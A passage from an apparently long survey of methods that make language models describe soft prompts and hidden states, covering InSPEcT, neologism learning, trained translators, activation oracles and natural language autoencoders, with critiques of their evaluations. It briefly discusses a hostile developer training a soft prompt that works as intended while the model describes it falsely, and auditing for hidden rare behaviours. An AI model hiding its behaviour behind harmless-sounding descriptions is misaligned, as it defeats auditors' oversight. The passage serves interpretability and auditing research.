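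This trend is some evidence that the model isn't simply guessing a common task. "Positive or negative" would be a good guess for any unknown classifier, but a guess would not improve as the soft prompt was trained on its task. Ramati and colleagues also checked whether the labels came from their example tasks, by leaving the examples out or replacing them with a nonsense string. Without examples, a soft prompt for news stories still produced "World! Business! Technology! Entertainment! Sports!", followed by a long run of other topics.

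Soft prompts also avoid a general objection to such methods. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some tasks, descriptions of hidden states contained nothing the describing model could not get from the original input text. A soft prompt has no input text, so the information in its description must come from its vectors, the examples or the model's general expectations.

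InSPEcT gave poor descriptions of soft prompts for TREC, where the task is to say what type of answer a question calls for. Ramati and colleagues left TREC out of their results for this reason and because the prompts themselves had low accuracy. They cite similar trouble in earlier work, although Khashabi and colleagues' prompts did well on this task. When a prompt barely works, one can't tell whether a poor description is the method's fault or whether the prompt encoded little about the task. InSPEcT also depends on the choice of layers. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, which used it as a baseline, reports that most of the 1,024 layer pairs in an 8-billion-parameter Llama gave nonsense, and that InSPEcT recovered about one in six of TREC's labels. One can search for the pair that gives the best description only if the task is known, because the descriptions have to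 be scored against it. For an unknown soft prompt, one would have to choose the layers using other prompts and hope that the choice carries over.

The results for SST-5, which sorts film reviews into five grades, show that a model can use labels missing from its description of a soft prompt. Many descriptions listed only "good", "bad" and "neutral", omitting "great" and "terrible". Ramati and colleagues suggest that these prompts may not cover the full range of grades, which would explain their accuracy of only 50% to 60%. With prompts whose descriptions had three labels, the model classified 39.8% of the "great" reviews as "good", but 55.4% correctly. It classified half of the "terrible" reviews as "bad", but 43.1% correctly. A label's absence from a description is therefore weak evidence that the soft prompt does not encode it.

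Ramati and colleagues also gave the model some accurate descriptions in place of the soft prompts:

| Task | Description used as a prompt | Accuracy with soft prompt (%) | Accuracy with description (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews: topic of a news story | "World, Technology, Sports, Business, Entertainment" | 95 | 8.4 |
| SST-2: film reviews, two classes | "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive, negative, or neutral" | 90 | 75 |
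| Subj: subjective or objective | A definition of the word "subjective" | 96 | 62 |

Picking one of the four news topics at random would score about 25%. A score of 8.4% suggests that the model mostly didn't answer with a topic, which is understandable because a bare list of topics contains no instruction. Ramati and colleagues did not intend their descriptions to replace the vectors. As with Zhang and colleagues' written instructions, a low score doesn't show that a description is wrong.

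### Bias words in descriptions of SNLI prompts

A developer usually knows what task a soft prompt was meant to learn, so it would be more useful to find out what else it has learned. Ramati and colleagues tested this on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Some words in SNLI occur more often with one answer than with the others, so a model can learn the shortcut of answering from those words without comparing the sentences.

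Ramati and colleagues trained ten soft prompts of 14 vectors, saving checkpoints of each over eight passes through the data. They patched the hidden states into a request to name the features used to classify each label. They then counted bias words in the generated texts, using an existing list to pick the five words with the strongest known false association with each answer. For comparison, they also counted the ten most frequent words in the texts and ten random ones. Relative to untrained prompts, the bias words became more common from early in training, while the comparison words became slightly less common.

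They then checked the model's predictions. For a word $w$ and the answer $c$ that it goes with, they took all examples containing $w$ and computed

$$\text{bias}=\text{share predicted as } c-\text{share that really are } c.$$

For example, "outside" is associated with entailment. If 65% of the examples containing it are entailments and the model predicts entailment for 70%, the bias is the difference, 5 percentage points. This difference was generally positive for bias words that appeared in the generated text and centred on zero for those that did not. A sign test, which compares how often the differences fall on either side of zero, gave a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

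So the texts carry some information about the model's errors, but this does not show that the vectors contain a rule like "outside means entailment" that the model applies. Training could separately make a prompt more likely to bring up SNLI's vocabulary and to cause SNLI's typical errors, neither of which we would expect from an untrained prompt. Pooling copies from different stages of training could then produce an association even if the two effects were unrelated. Comparing prompts from the same stage would help to rule this out.

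The word counts have a similar weakness, since bias words may come up only because they are common in SNLI. Ramati and colleagues took their comparison words from the generated texts, which does not rule this out. A better comparison would have used words that are equally common in SNLI but not tied to any particular answer. The p-value probably also overstates the evidence, because a sign test assumes independent observations and these came from only ten training runs.

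Ramati and colleagues describe an experiment that has yet to be done, in which one would change the description, turn it back into vectors, and see whether the model's performance changes accordingly. Until someone does this, a bias word in a description is a good reason to test the model's predictions for that bias, which is easy to do. The absence of such words is weaker evidence about bias, and an auditor would also need to know which words to look for.

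### Learned words that a model can define

InSPEcT has to overwrite hidden states because a soft prompt has no name to use in a question. Neologism learning, proposed in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), avoids this problem by training a vector as a new word. The method adds the word to a frozen model's vocabulary, places it in ordinary sentences and trains only its embedding.

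Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried this on Gemma 3 4B. Each training question ended with "Give me a ___ answer", with a new word in the gap, and was paired with an answer that had some property, such as being a single sentence long. The training objective was to make that answer more probable, both in absolute terms and relative to the model's default answer. The researchers then asked the model what the word meant, although no training example had described it.

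To check the replies, they introduced *plug-in evaluation*. This replaces the learned word with the model's description of it and measures how much of the trained behaviour returns:

$$\frac{\text{score with the description}-\text{score of the plain model}}{\text{score of the training data}-\text{score of the plain model}}.$$

The plain model's answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for the single-sentence word averaged 1.2. The model gave "statement" as one synonym for that word. Asking for "a statement answer" lowered the average to 7.0 sentences, so the score is (42.9 − 7.0)/(42.9 − 1.2), or 86%.

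Hewitt and colleagues also asked the model twelve questions, such as what characterises answers of this kind. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the replies into one instruction. The table gives plug-in scores for that instruction and the most effective single synonym, next to the learned word's own score.

| Trained behaviour | Learned word (%) | Condensed instruction (%) | Best synonym (%) |
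|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| Single-sentence answers | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

Some of the synonyms worked on the model although no person would have chosen them. Hewitt and colleagues call these *machine-only synonyms*. In an informal test, the model made up an explanation that the single-sentence word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", then offered "lack" as a synonym. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 37 sentences to 4, although that model had never received the learned vector. But another suggested synonym, "record", left the length unchanged.

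Other synonyms probably reflect where training started. The vectors for frequent use of "like" and for wrong answers both started from the embedding of "single". The model's synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single" for the "like" vector, and "small", "tiny", "little" and "mini" for the wrong-answer vector. These seem related to "single", and they did little to reproduce the behaviour. But the vector for refusals also started from "single", and its synonyms included "unproductive" and "nonfunctional", so training had affected the synonyms in that case.

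Even a perfect plug-in score doesn't prove a description right. The word for wrong answers was trained on replies that were factually wrong or fatally flawed, but its condensed instruction told the model to reply mostly with one random word or a random string of characters, and not to use complete sentences. The instruction scored 127% because nonsense also counts as a wrong answer. Gemma may also display the behaviour while answering the questions, and Gemini could then base its condensed instruction on what it observed rather than on Gemma's description. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with the word for frequent use of "like".

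### Soft prompts trained inside a sentence

*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, a web article from April 2026, applies the same procedure to soft prompts for three target behaviours, again in Gemma 3 4B. This is the article in which the soft prompt for conciseness had "London" as its nearest word. For the first two targets, the teacher was the model given a real instruction, such as "Be concise". Training adjusted the soft prompt's four vectors to reduce the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the teacher's predictions and those of the model with the soft prompt.

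The article compares two ways of placing the vectors. The usual way puts them before the user's message. The other, which the article calls contextualisation, puts them in the blank of a short phrase. Each training step picked at random from "Be ___", "Act ___", "Please ___", "You should ___" and the vectors alone followed by a full stop, so that the vectors would not depend on one phrasing. Hewitt and colleagues had seen such a dependence with their learned words. Words trained in a single sentence pattern closed 101% of the gap in that pattern but 75% over a set of reworded requests. Training on several patterns raised the 75% to 96%.

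For the instruction "Be concise", the framed soft prompt closed 99% of the divergence, slightly more than the ordinary one. When the researcher asked the model what the ordinary prompt meant, its best reply was that the user had asked for a summary of the initial instruction "in a concise way". Other replies were "Rewrite" and "Continue the text". Replies for the framed prompt included the exact instruction, "Be concise", and "Please be brief and concise".

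With the ordinary soft prompt for Spanish, the model wrote all its descriptions in Spanish, because the vectors affected the description as they would any other output. In the quoted replies, the model never stated the instruction, though a person could have guessed it from the language. With the framed version, it replied in English with "Please respond in Spanish" and "Speak in Spanish".

The third target came from a *steering vector*, a direction added to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour, rather than from an instruction. The researcher used one that turns Gemma from a helpful assistant into a brooding literary narrator, then trained soft prompts to imitate the result. The ordinary soft prompt closed 76% of the divergence and the framed one 66%. The model's descriptions of the framed prompt included "Emulate J.G. Ballard", a dark and self-aware narrator, and two things that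 don't exist, "the voice of Iaeb Jagthos" and "a Bijagalese windjammer". A shorter account by the same researcher, *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* (2026), adds William S. Burroughs. It also mentions success with a prompt for wrong answers, but gives no figures.

To look for the reason, the article compares sparse-autoencoder features at layer 17, in the middle of the network. It lists the features active when the model receives the real instruction or the steering vector, then counts how many are also active for each soft prompt.

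| Target | Features active for the target | Also active for the ordinary prompt | Also active for the framed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Be concise" | 532 | 5 (0.9%) | 36 (6.8%) |
| Answer in Spanish | 210 | 10 (4.8%) | 27 (12.9%) |
| Steering vector | 3,579 | 21 (0.6%) | 73 (2.0%) |

The framed prompts always shared more features with the target than the ordinary prompts did, and for the two instructions, some of these features were related to the instruction. The framed conciseness prompt shared features labelled "conciseness / summary" and "length / brevity", and the framed Spanish prompt shared one labelled "Spanish questions". The ordinary conciseness prompt shared only a few features, mostly ones that detect noise and anomalies. The framed prompts' hidden states were also closer to those of normal text. The article infers that a model can describe a vector when it can process the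 vector as it would a word.

The article's conclusion that framing recovers the instruction's internal features is too strong, since at least 87% of the target's features were missing in every case. In the steering vector case, neither soft prompt activated the strongest features, which concern tone, although both reproduced much of the style. The features that the ordinary prompt shared in that case were all noise and anomaly detectors, so a shared feature doesn't necessarily mean shared content. The framed prompt did activate features for proper nouns and literary self-reference, which are the article's evidence that the vectors encode becoming a named character. But a frame like "Be ___" may itself favour a character, so it could account for some of these features.

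Conciseness was also an easy case. The real instruction was "Be concise" and one of the frames was "Be ___", so the vectors could succeed by standing in for a single existing word. Where no such word existed, the descriptions were scattered and partly invented. The article reports no test in which the model describes random or untrained vectors in the same frames, which would show how much the frame contributes to a sensible-sounding reply. The results are promising, but they come from one researcher testing three targets on one model of 4 billion parameters, and others have yet to confirm them on larger models and ordinary tasks.

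### Reading a vector and training a readable one

InSPEcT works on existing soft prompts, while framing and neologism learning require control over the training. Judging by the figures for conciseness, a developer who trains soft prompts in-house could use frames for simple behaviours with little downside, and could then ask the model about the result as a first check. An auditor who receives a finished soft prompt can't train it with a frame.

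The auditor could train a framed prompt to imitate the finished one and ask the model to describe the imitation. The steering-vector experiment did much the same with a behaviour that did not come from any text. Any description would apply to the imitation, which in that experiment left about a third of the divergence unexplained. An imitation like that could easily miss a harmful behaviour that appears only in rare cases, since the behaviour would add little to the average divergence that training reduces.

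Training inside a frame doesn't guarantee an accurate description either. The loss in the April 2026 article rewards matching the target behaviour, and the accurate descriptions were a by-product. A hostile developer could add a second term that rewards a harmless-sounding description of the vectors, much as Khashabi and colleagues did to get misleading nearest words. Neither the article nor the work by Hewitt and colleagues includes an attempt to train a vector that works as intended while the model describes it falsely.

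## Translators trained to read soft prompts, and tests of their descriptions

InSPEcT relies on whatever ability an ordinary model has to describe hidden states patched into it. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026), Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill instead train a *translator*, a model that takes a soft prompt as input and writes a description of the prompt's task.

Training a translator requires many soft prompts paired with correct descriptions, but nobody knows the full correct description of any soft prompt. Kongsomjit and colleagues instead used a description of the task each soft prompt had learned. Each soft prompt also needs its own training dataset, so they had to build collections of datasets.

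The first collection has 5,500 small classification datasets, with 2.75 million sentences in total. For each dataset, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model made up five related labels, such as "star, comet, galaxy, planet, nebula", then wrote 100 sentences for each label. The dataset's description is its list of labels. Using closely related labels improved the translator. One trained on an earlier version with unrelated labels found only two of the five grades in a soft prompt for SST-5, while the final one found all five.

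The second collection comes from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public set of 1,616 language tasks with written instructions. After filtering, 539 tasks remained for training the translator and 96 for testing it, each with 500 input-answer pairs. Each task's written instruction serves as its description, and the training tasks also have ten paraphrases of that instruction.

Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors for each task, using Llama 3.1 8B. To make a translator, they trained a copy of the same model with LoRA, minimising the teacher-forced cross-entropy of the description given the soft prompt. They trained a separate translator on each collection. A translator probably works only for soft prompts made for its own base model, although they did not test this.

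### Scores against InSPEcT

The table compares the classification translator with InSPEcT. Recall is the same measure as Ramati and colleagues' Class Rate, while F1 also penalises extra labels.

| Soft prompts for | Translator: recall (%) | InSPEcT: recall (%) | Translator: F1 (%) | InSPEcT: F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SST-5 | 100 | 60 | 71 | 40 |
| Subj | 100 | 100 | 80 | 50 |
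| AGNews | 100 | 100 | 57 | 44 |
| TREC | 83 | 16 | 62 | 18 |
| Held-out label sets from the first collection | 80 | 0 | 68 | 0 |

For AGNews, the translator's output listed the four correct topics and then "contracts, agreements, deals, real, estate, area". Only four of the ten words were right, so F1 was 57% despite perfect recall. On the held-out tasks of the second collection, the general translator's texts had a word overlap (ROUGE-L) of 0.238 with the true instructions, compared with 0.143 for InSPEcT.

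InSPEcT's zero in the last row reflects its dependence on the choice of layers. Trying all 1,024 layer pairs takes about 25 minutes per task on a fast processor, or about 95 days for the whole classification collection. Kongsomjit and colleagues therefore picked the best pair on 50 training tasks and used it for all the held-out ones. That pair didn't carry over to new soft prompts, but others might have worked.

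The translator also gave good descriptions of some soft prompts that worked poorly, though Ramati and colleagues had found that less accurate prompts gave worse descriptions. One prompt that sorted sentences into pity, empathy, compassion, mercy and sorrow was right only 41% of the time, but the translator listed all five labels and nothing else. Kongsomjit and colleagues suggest that such a prompt may encode the right instructions and that the 8-billion-parameter model fails to carry them out. A simpler explanation is that the prompt encodes the list of labels, which is easy to learn, but not much information on how to choose among them. The labels are near-synonyms, which would limit the accuracy of any classifier.

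### Using the description as a prompt

Kongsomjit and colleagues also tested the descriptions as ordinary prompts, because word overlap with the true instruction doesn't show whether a description is useful. For each held-out task, they sampled ten descriptions from the general translator, tried each on the soft prompt's training examples and kept the best. They then gave that description to the base model with new inputs and used ROUGE-L again, this time to measure the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones.

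| Prompt | Average score on the task |
|---|---|
| Soft prompt | about 0.70 |
| True task description | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase of the true description | 0.27 |
| Translator's description, best of ten | 0.22 |
| Translator's description, without selection | 0.18 |
| InSPEcT's description | about 0.09 |

The two scores for the true description come from the tasks used to train the translator, so they are only a rough guide to its scores on held-out tasks. But Kongsomjit and colleagues report that the translator's texts also came close to the true description's score on held-out tasks, and that a quarter of them matched or beat it.

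The best-of-ten score is about 32% of the soft prompt's, which makes the translator look like a poor reader. However, the true description scores little better. One can split the soft prompt's lead over the translator into the part that the true description also loses and the part that only the translator loses. The fairer figure for the translator is the one without selection, since nobody picked the best of ten wordings of the true description:

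$$0.70-0.18=(0.70-0.24)+(0.24-0.18)=0.46+0.06.$$

By this estimate, the translator's failure to recover the task description accounts for about 11% of the gap, or 17% if the paraphrase is the standard. With the best of ten, that failure accounts for at most 10%. The rest of the gap comes from the limits of the worded instructions themselves.

That limit is specific to these instructions, this model and this score. If the correct answer is "A" and the model writes "The correct answer is A", ROUGE-L gives a score of 0.33 because only one of the five words matches. The soft prompt could learn from 450 examples that the answer is a single letter, and a sentence asking for only the letter might recover much of the difference. The model matters too, since all the fluent descriptions scored higher when Kongsomjit and colleagues gave them to GPT-4o-mini. A soft prompt may also have learned regularities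 in its training data that the official instruction never mentions. A perfect translator's description would include these and might score higher than the true description. The 11% to 17% is therefore better treated as a minimum for what the translator fails to read.

The test is also fairly easy to pass. About 84% of the translator's descriptions did at least as well as a generic prompt, which told the model only that it would get an input and should predict the output. But 47% of InSPEcT's descriptions also did, even though they often had nothing to do with the task. Doing at least as well as a generic prompt on one task is therefore weak evidence that a description is right.

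### Correct labels and invented details

The general translator always writes fluent instructions, so its mistakes are hard to spot unless you know the task. For a soft prompt trained on the film reviews of SST-5, it wrote that the model should classify a sentence as "INVITATION", "RETWEET" or "INFO", which is entirely wrong. The classification translator recovered all five grades from a soft prompt for the same task, so the first soft prompt probably contained this information too, and the general translator failed to read it.

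More often, the description was partly right:

- For Subj, it gave the correct labels, "subjective" and "objective", but said that the texts were Amazon food reviews and that a review is objective if "it can be answered with a yes/no question".
- For TREC, it named three of the six answer types and told the model to output the name of a city.
- One held-out task asks whether one sentence could be the result of another. The translator gave the two labels, "plausible" and "not plausible", but thought that the task was to judge explanations of plot holes.

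In each case, the translator recovered the labels more accurately than the instructions for using them. This would make sense if the vectors mainly encode the permitted answers and the translator fills in the rest from instructions it saw in training. The recovered labels are hard to explain as guesses. From a soft prompt for five types of drug, the classification translator wrote "antiviral, antibiotic, analgesic, antifungal, antiseptic", which includes four of the five labels, and it would be unlikely to mention drugs if it ignored the vectors.

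Kongsomjit and colleagues concede that their translator learns to describe the task but not how the soft prompt solves it. For example, one soft prompt might make the model weigh a whole review and another might make it count negative words. Both would have the same target text in training, so the translator would learn to ignore any difference between them. Likewise, in SNLI, a prompt that uses the word "outside" as a shortcut and one that compares the sentences would both have the official instruction as their target. As a remedy, Kongsomjit and colleagues suggest building tasks out of known sub-tasks and training the translator to list them, but they have not tried this.

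### The describer's own knowledge

A describer is itself a language model, so its descriptions may reflect what it learned in training rather than what it is given to describe. Millicent Li and colleagues examined this problem in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*. They call information *privileged* if one can get it from a model's internal states but not from the model's input or by prompting it.

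They tested Patchscopes and a trained describer based on LatentQA, a dataset and method that Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024. LatentQA starts with a prompt that gives the model some attribute, for example by telling it to act like a pirate. The experimenter records the model's hidden states and trains a second model to answer questions about them, such as what tone the assistant has. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a commercial language model wrote the prompts, questions and answers.

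Millicent Li and colleagues first tested describers on factual questions from earlier evaluations, such as the currency of a country named in the text, and found that hidden states gave no overall advantage. They compared each describer with the same model given the original text and the question, but no hidden states. With Llama 3, the LatentQA describer and this text-only baseline both averaged 64%, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. With a Ministral model, the baseline led by 68% to 61%.

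They then trained a third model to reconstruct the input text from the hidden states. Answering the questions from the reconstructed text also gave about 64%. A describer could therefore succeed by recovering the input text, which researchers now call *text inversion*, and then answering from its own knowledge. The benchmark can't rule this out, but the result doesn't prove that the describers work this way.

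For a stricter test, Millicent Li and colleagues trained the target model on biographies of people they had made up. The describer had never seen these biographies, so it could learn the facts only from the target's hidden states. The table shows how often each method named a person's country, given only text that mentions the person by name.

| Version of the biographies | Text-only baseline (%) | Patchscopes (%) | LatentQA describer (%) |
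|---|---|---|---|
| Countries fit the names | 36 | 17 | 72 |
| Same facts, shuffled among the people | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Invented names and countries | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row makes the 72% less impressive, because the describer's advantage vanished when a name no longer hinted at the country. Even when given hidden states from the model trained on the shuffled facts, the describer guessed the original facts more accurately than the shuffled ones.

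Reversing the roles led to the same conclusion. A describer trained on the invented people, reading a target that knew nothing about them, still gave the "right" answer to between 12% and 45% of questions, depending on the attribute. Millicent Li and colleagues say a faithful reading should have scored zero. Some of these answers were lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. But the target had never learned which values were possible, so even in guessing among them the describer was using its own knowledge.

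Only the second half of this critique applies to the soft-prompt translator, because a soft prompt has no input text to invert. The counterpart of the invented people would be soft prompts trained to answer with made-up labels, such as "blicket" for sports news and "dax" for business. If a translator wrote out these words, it could have got them only from the vectors. Kongsomjit and colleagues used ordinary words and instructions, which leaves more room for the translator to fill in likely text without reading it from the vectors, especially in the details around the labels.

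### Activation oracles

The most direct reply to the critique came from Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) in *Activation Oracles*. They broadened the training to about a million examples. They added yes/no questions about texts and a task of predicting the words before or after the recorded hidden states. They call the resulting describers *activation oracles*, "activation" being another word for a hidden state. An oracle receives a vector $v$ at a placeholder whose own hidden state is $h$:

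$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

This scales every vector to the length of the placeholder's hidden state, so the same oracle can take vectors from different sources. Like the nearest-word check, it discards any information in the vector's length.

Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the test with invented people, because the original data were not public, and used the shuffled version. The oracles were made from the original models and were not trained on the biographies. With open models, an untrained describer scored about 5% and a trained one about 14%. With Claude Haiku 3.5, the trained describer reached 35%. So trained describers can recover some information that is in neither the input text nor their own training data. Karvonen and colleagues add that low scores may not be due to the oracle, because the facts may be only weakly present in the hidden states. The models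 that had learned the biographies answered over 80% of open questions about them correctly but did little better than chance on reworded yes/no questions.

In another test, models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracles identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles are often wrong and don't express uncertainty.

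In their post *current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) were less impressed with the released oracles, which they tried on new problems. About half the answers in one sample were too vague to check. Their most telling experiment used pairs of maths problems, one complete and one with a necessary fact missing. They found 54 short phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that the model had written in its reasoning on both kinds of problem. An oracle that read more than the words should have answered differently for the two kinds of problem. The oracle gave the same classification for both in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified the missing fact.

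Jakkli and colleagues also found a case where the describer drew on its own knowledge. They asked an oracle built from Qwen3, a Chinese model that withholds facts about politically sensitive subjects, what the model was hiding. On Falun Gong and Tiananmen, the oracle sometimes revealed more when it received no hidden states. Its fine-tuning had apparently loosened the restrictions on sharing what it already knew.

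Some results favoured the oracle. Jakkli and colleagues added a "pirate" direction to a model's hidden states, too weak to change the text noticeably. The oracle detected the change, but a model reading only the text found nothing unusual, so the oracle's answer must have come from the hidden states.

Three months later, Nanda and Karvonen co-wrote a partial reply, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), led by Bauer and De Schamphelaere. The team argues that near-chance results on yes/no questions largely reflect poor calibration. Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question, but they still give "Yes" a higher probability when it is correct. On a task of detecting flattery in a model's reasoning, an oracle had an accuracy of 50% but an AUC of 0.83. AUC is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 means guessing. Poor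 calibration can't be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues had already reported an AUC of 0.60 on their own flattery test.

Bauer and colleagues also criticise the LatentQA data. Its questions often concern details of a prompt that are hard to retrieve from the hidden states, so an oracle trained on them learns to guess. The soft-prompt translator has the same problem. Its training targets are full instructions, and the loss rewards it for supplying every detail, including details the vectors may not hold. This could be where the Amazon reviews and plot holes came from.

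As a replacement, Bauer and colleagues split the target model's written reasoning in two and had another model write questions about the second part that are hard to answer from the first part's text. With this and other changes, the score on their new benchmark rose from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance, although they call the gains in capability marginal.

Their most useful suggestion for readers is to ask for a description ten times and see whether the answers agree. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten answers agreed, which happened for 19.4% of the items, the shared answer was right 94.3% of the time. The same check would be easy to run on a soft-prompt translator. It would help catch random inventions, but an error that comes from the translator's training might well recur in all ten answers.

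### Rebuilding the vector from its description

The soft-prompt translator, the LatentQA describer and the activation oracles all learned from examples with known answers, and for soft prompts such answers are only approximate. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic found a way around this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One model writes a description $z$ of a hidden state $h$, and a second model, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a vector $\hat h(z)$. Training rewards the first model when the squared distance $\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2$ is small. To report the result, they compare the average error with that of always guessing the average hidden state $\bar h$:

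$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}.$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. On three Claude models, the systems scored 0.3 to 0.4 after an initial stage in which the describer learned to summarise the text before the hidden state, and they later reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. A penalty for drifting from the style of the initial summaries keeps it in English. The describer could still encode information in its choice of words, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor relies on the meaning of the descriptions.

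The description can still contain false claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, the describer might name a source that the text doesn't mention. False claims were common and did not become rarer with training, although claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

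Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this weakness is built into the method. A successful reconstruction shows that the description is enough to *identify* the hidden state, and a false sentence can do that as well as a true one. If the describer always names a certain king when the text concerns his dynasty, the reconstructor can learn to recover the dynasty from the king's name. Paraphrasing the description, for example by translating it into French, wouldn't reveal the error, because the new version would name the same king. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found such false but useful wording in an artificial setting where the truth was known. The wording appeared consistently when the describer and reconstructor were trained together.

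Results from an independent version of the method, developed by Chalnev, also call for caution. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports his finding that a description picked out the right hidden state from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip from hidden state to description and back worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple classifiers trained on the same hidden states identified their contents better than the descriptions did.

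Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested descriptions by editing them. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description of one hidden state suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, reconstructed a hidden state from each version and added the difference to the model's hidden state. The model then switched to the new rhymes about half the time, so the description had captured something that influenced the output. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show a causal link. However, they discuss a similar experiment, where an edit changed which answers the model expected to earn a reward, and point out that the state need not be a belief. It might equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards one answer.

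Some evidence suggests that the method can describe vectors that have no source text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted hidden states, as in "king minus man plus woman". The descriptions mostly named the word that completes the analogy and rarely the one subtracted. No single text had produced these vectors, so the describer could not simply have recovered an input.

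Soft prompts would be a harder case, because they can produce hidden states very unlike those of ordinary text, as the conciseness prompt in Gemma did. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text might describe these states badly, but it would probably also reconstruct them badly, and an auditor could see from the poor reconstruction that the description shouldn't be trusted. Kongsomjit and colleagues' translator provides no such check, and its mistaken account of retweets and invitations reads as smoothly as its correct descriptions.

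## Rebuilding the source text from memory slots

Memory slots, unlike soft prompts, are made from a source text, so a reconstruction can be compared with the original. In a reconstruction test, the reader model receives the slots and a signal to start copying, then writes out the text by greedy decoding. How strongly a good copy is evidence that the slots encode the text depends on the score used and on how much of the text the reader could have guessed without the slots.

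### Scoring a rebuilt text

Suppose the source is "Dr Okafor opened the clinic in Leeds in March 2014 with twelve beds and two nurses". The reader writes the same sentence from one compressor's slots, but with 2017 instead of 2014. It writes "In March 2014 Dr Okafor opened the clinic in Leeds with twelve beds and two nurses" from another's, which changes the word order but keeps the facts. The table shows the scores for both copies, counting each of the 16 words as a token and ignoring capitals.

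| Measure | Wrong year | True but reordered |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match up to the first error | 0.56 | 0 |
| Token accuracy, position by position | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| BLEU | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| BERTScore | near 1 | near 1 |
| Share of entities kept | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Exact match here is the share of the text that the reader reproduces before its first error, which is how Ge and colleagues define it for ICAE. Nine of the 16 words come before the wrong year. BLEU takes the sequences of one, two, three and four words in the copy, finds what share of each also occurs in the source, and combines the four shares, with a penalty for copies that are too short. For the wrong year this gives

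$$\left(\tfrac{15}{16}\cdot\tfrac{13}{15}\cdot\tfrac{11}{14}\cdot\tfrac{9}{13}\right)^{1/4}\approx 0.82.$$

ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps.

BERTScore compares hidden states instead of words. It runs both texts through a language model, pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, and averages the cosine similarities. Two different years in the same position in a sentence have similar hidden states. If the unchanged words scored 0.99 and the wrong year 0.90 (invented figures), the average would be 0.98. The last measure counts how many of the source's names, places, dates and numbers the copy keeps. The source has five (Okafor, Leeds, March 2014, twelve and two), and the copy with the wrong year keeps four.

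BLEU and ROUGE-L are both higher for the false copy than for the true one. In a text of 512 tokens with a single wrong year, BLEU would still be 0.995. Counting entities catches the error, but it would miss "two beds and twelve nurses", which keeps all five entities and gets two facts wrong.

### ICAE's copies and their errors

Ge and colleagues tested ICAE after its first phase of training, with 128 slots and a 7-billion-parameter Llama. It restored texts of up to about 300 tokens, a compression ratio of 2.3, almost perfectly. At 500 tokens, a ratio of 3.9, the median BLEU was still above 0.98, but the median exact match was only about 0.6. The reader typically made its first mistake about 300 tokens in, then mostly recovered. With 64 or 32 slots for the same 500 tokens, BLEU fell much further. Ge and colleagues concluded that going beyond a ratio of 4 was "rather challenging".

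They also measured how well the reader predicted the text that came next. Replacing the original text with slots raised the reader's perplexity by 0.16 at a compression ratio of 1, by 0.32 at 2 and by 0.49 at 4. Some information was evidently lost or became harder to use even at a ratio of 1, where there were as many slots as tokens.

Ge and colleagues give the abstract of a research paper as an example of a restored text. "Large pretrained language models" became "Large pretrained models", and "The results prove" became "The experimental evidence proves". They compare such substitutions to the mistakes people make when they memorise a text. But other errors in the example are worse than paraphrase. The abstract's main finding is that in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input, behaves similarly to finetuning. In the restored version, it "behaves like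 us to the same extent". Most of the surrounding text is verbatim, so losing the main finding would barely lower an average score.

### Random text and the reader's share

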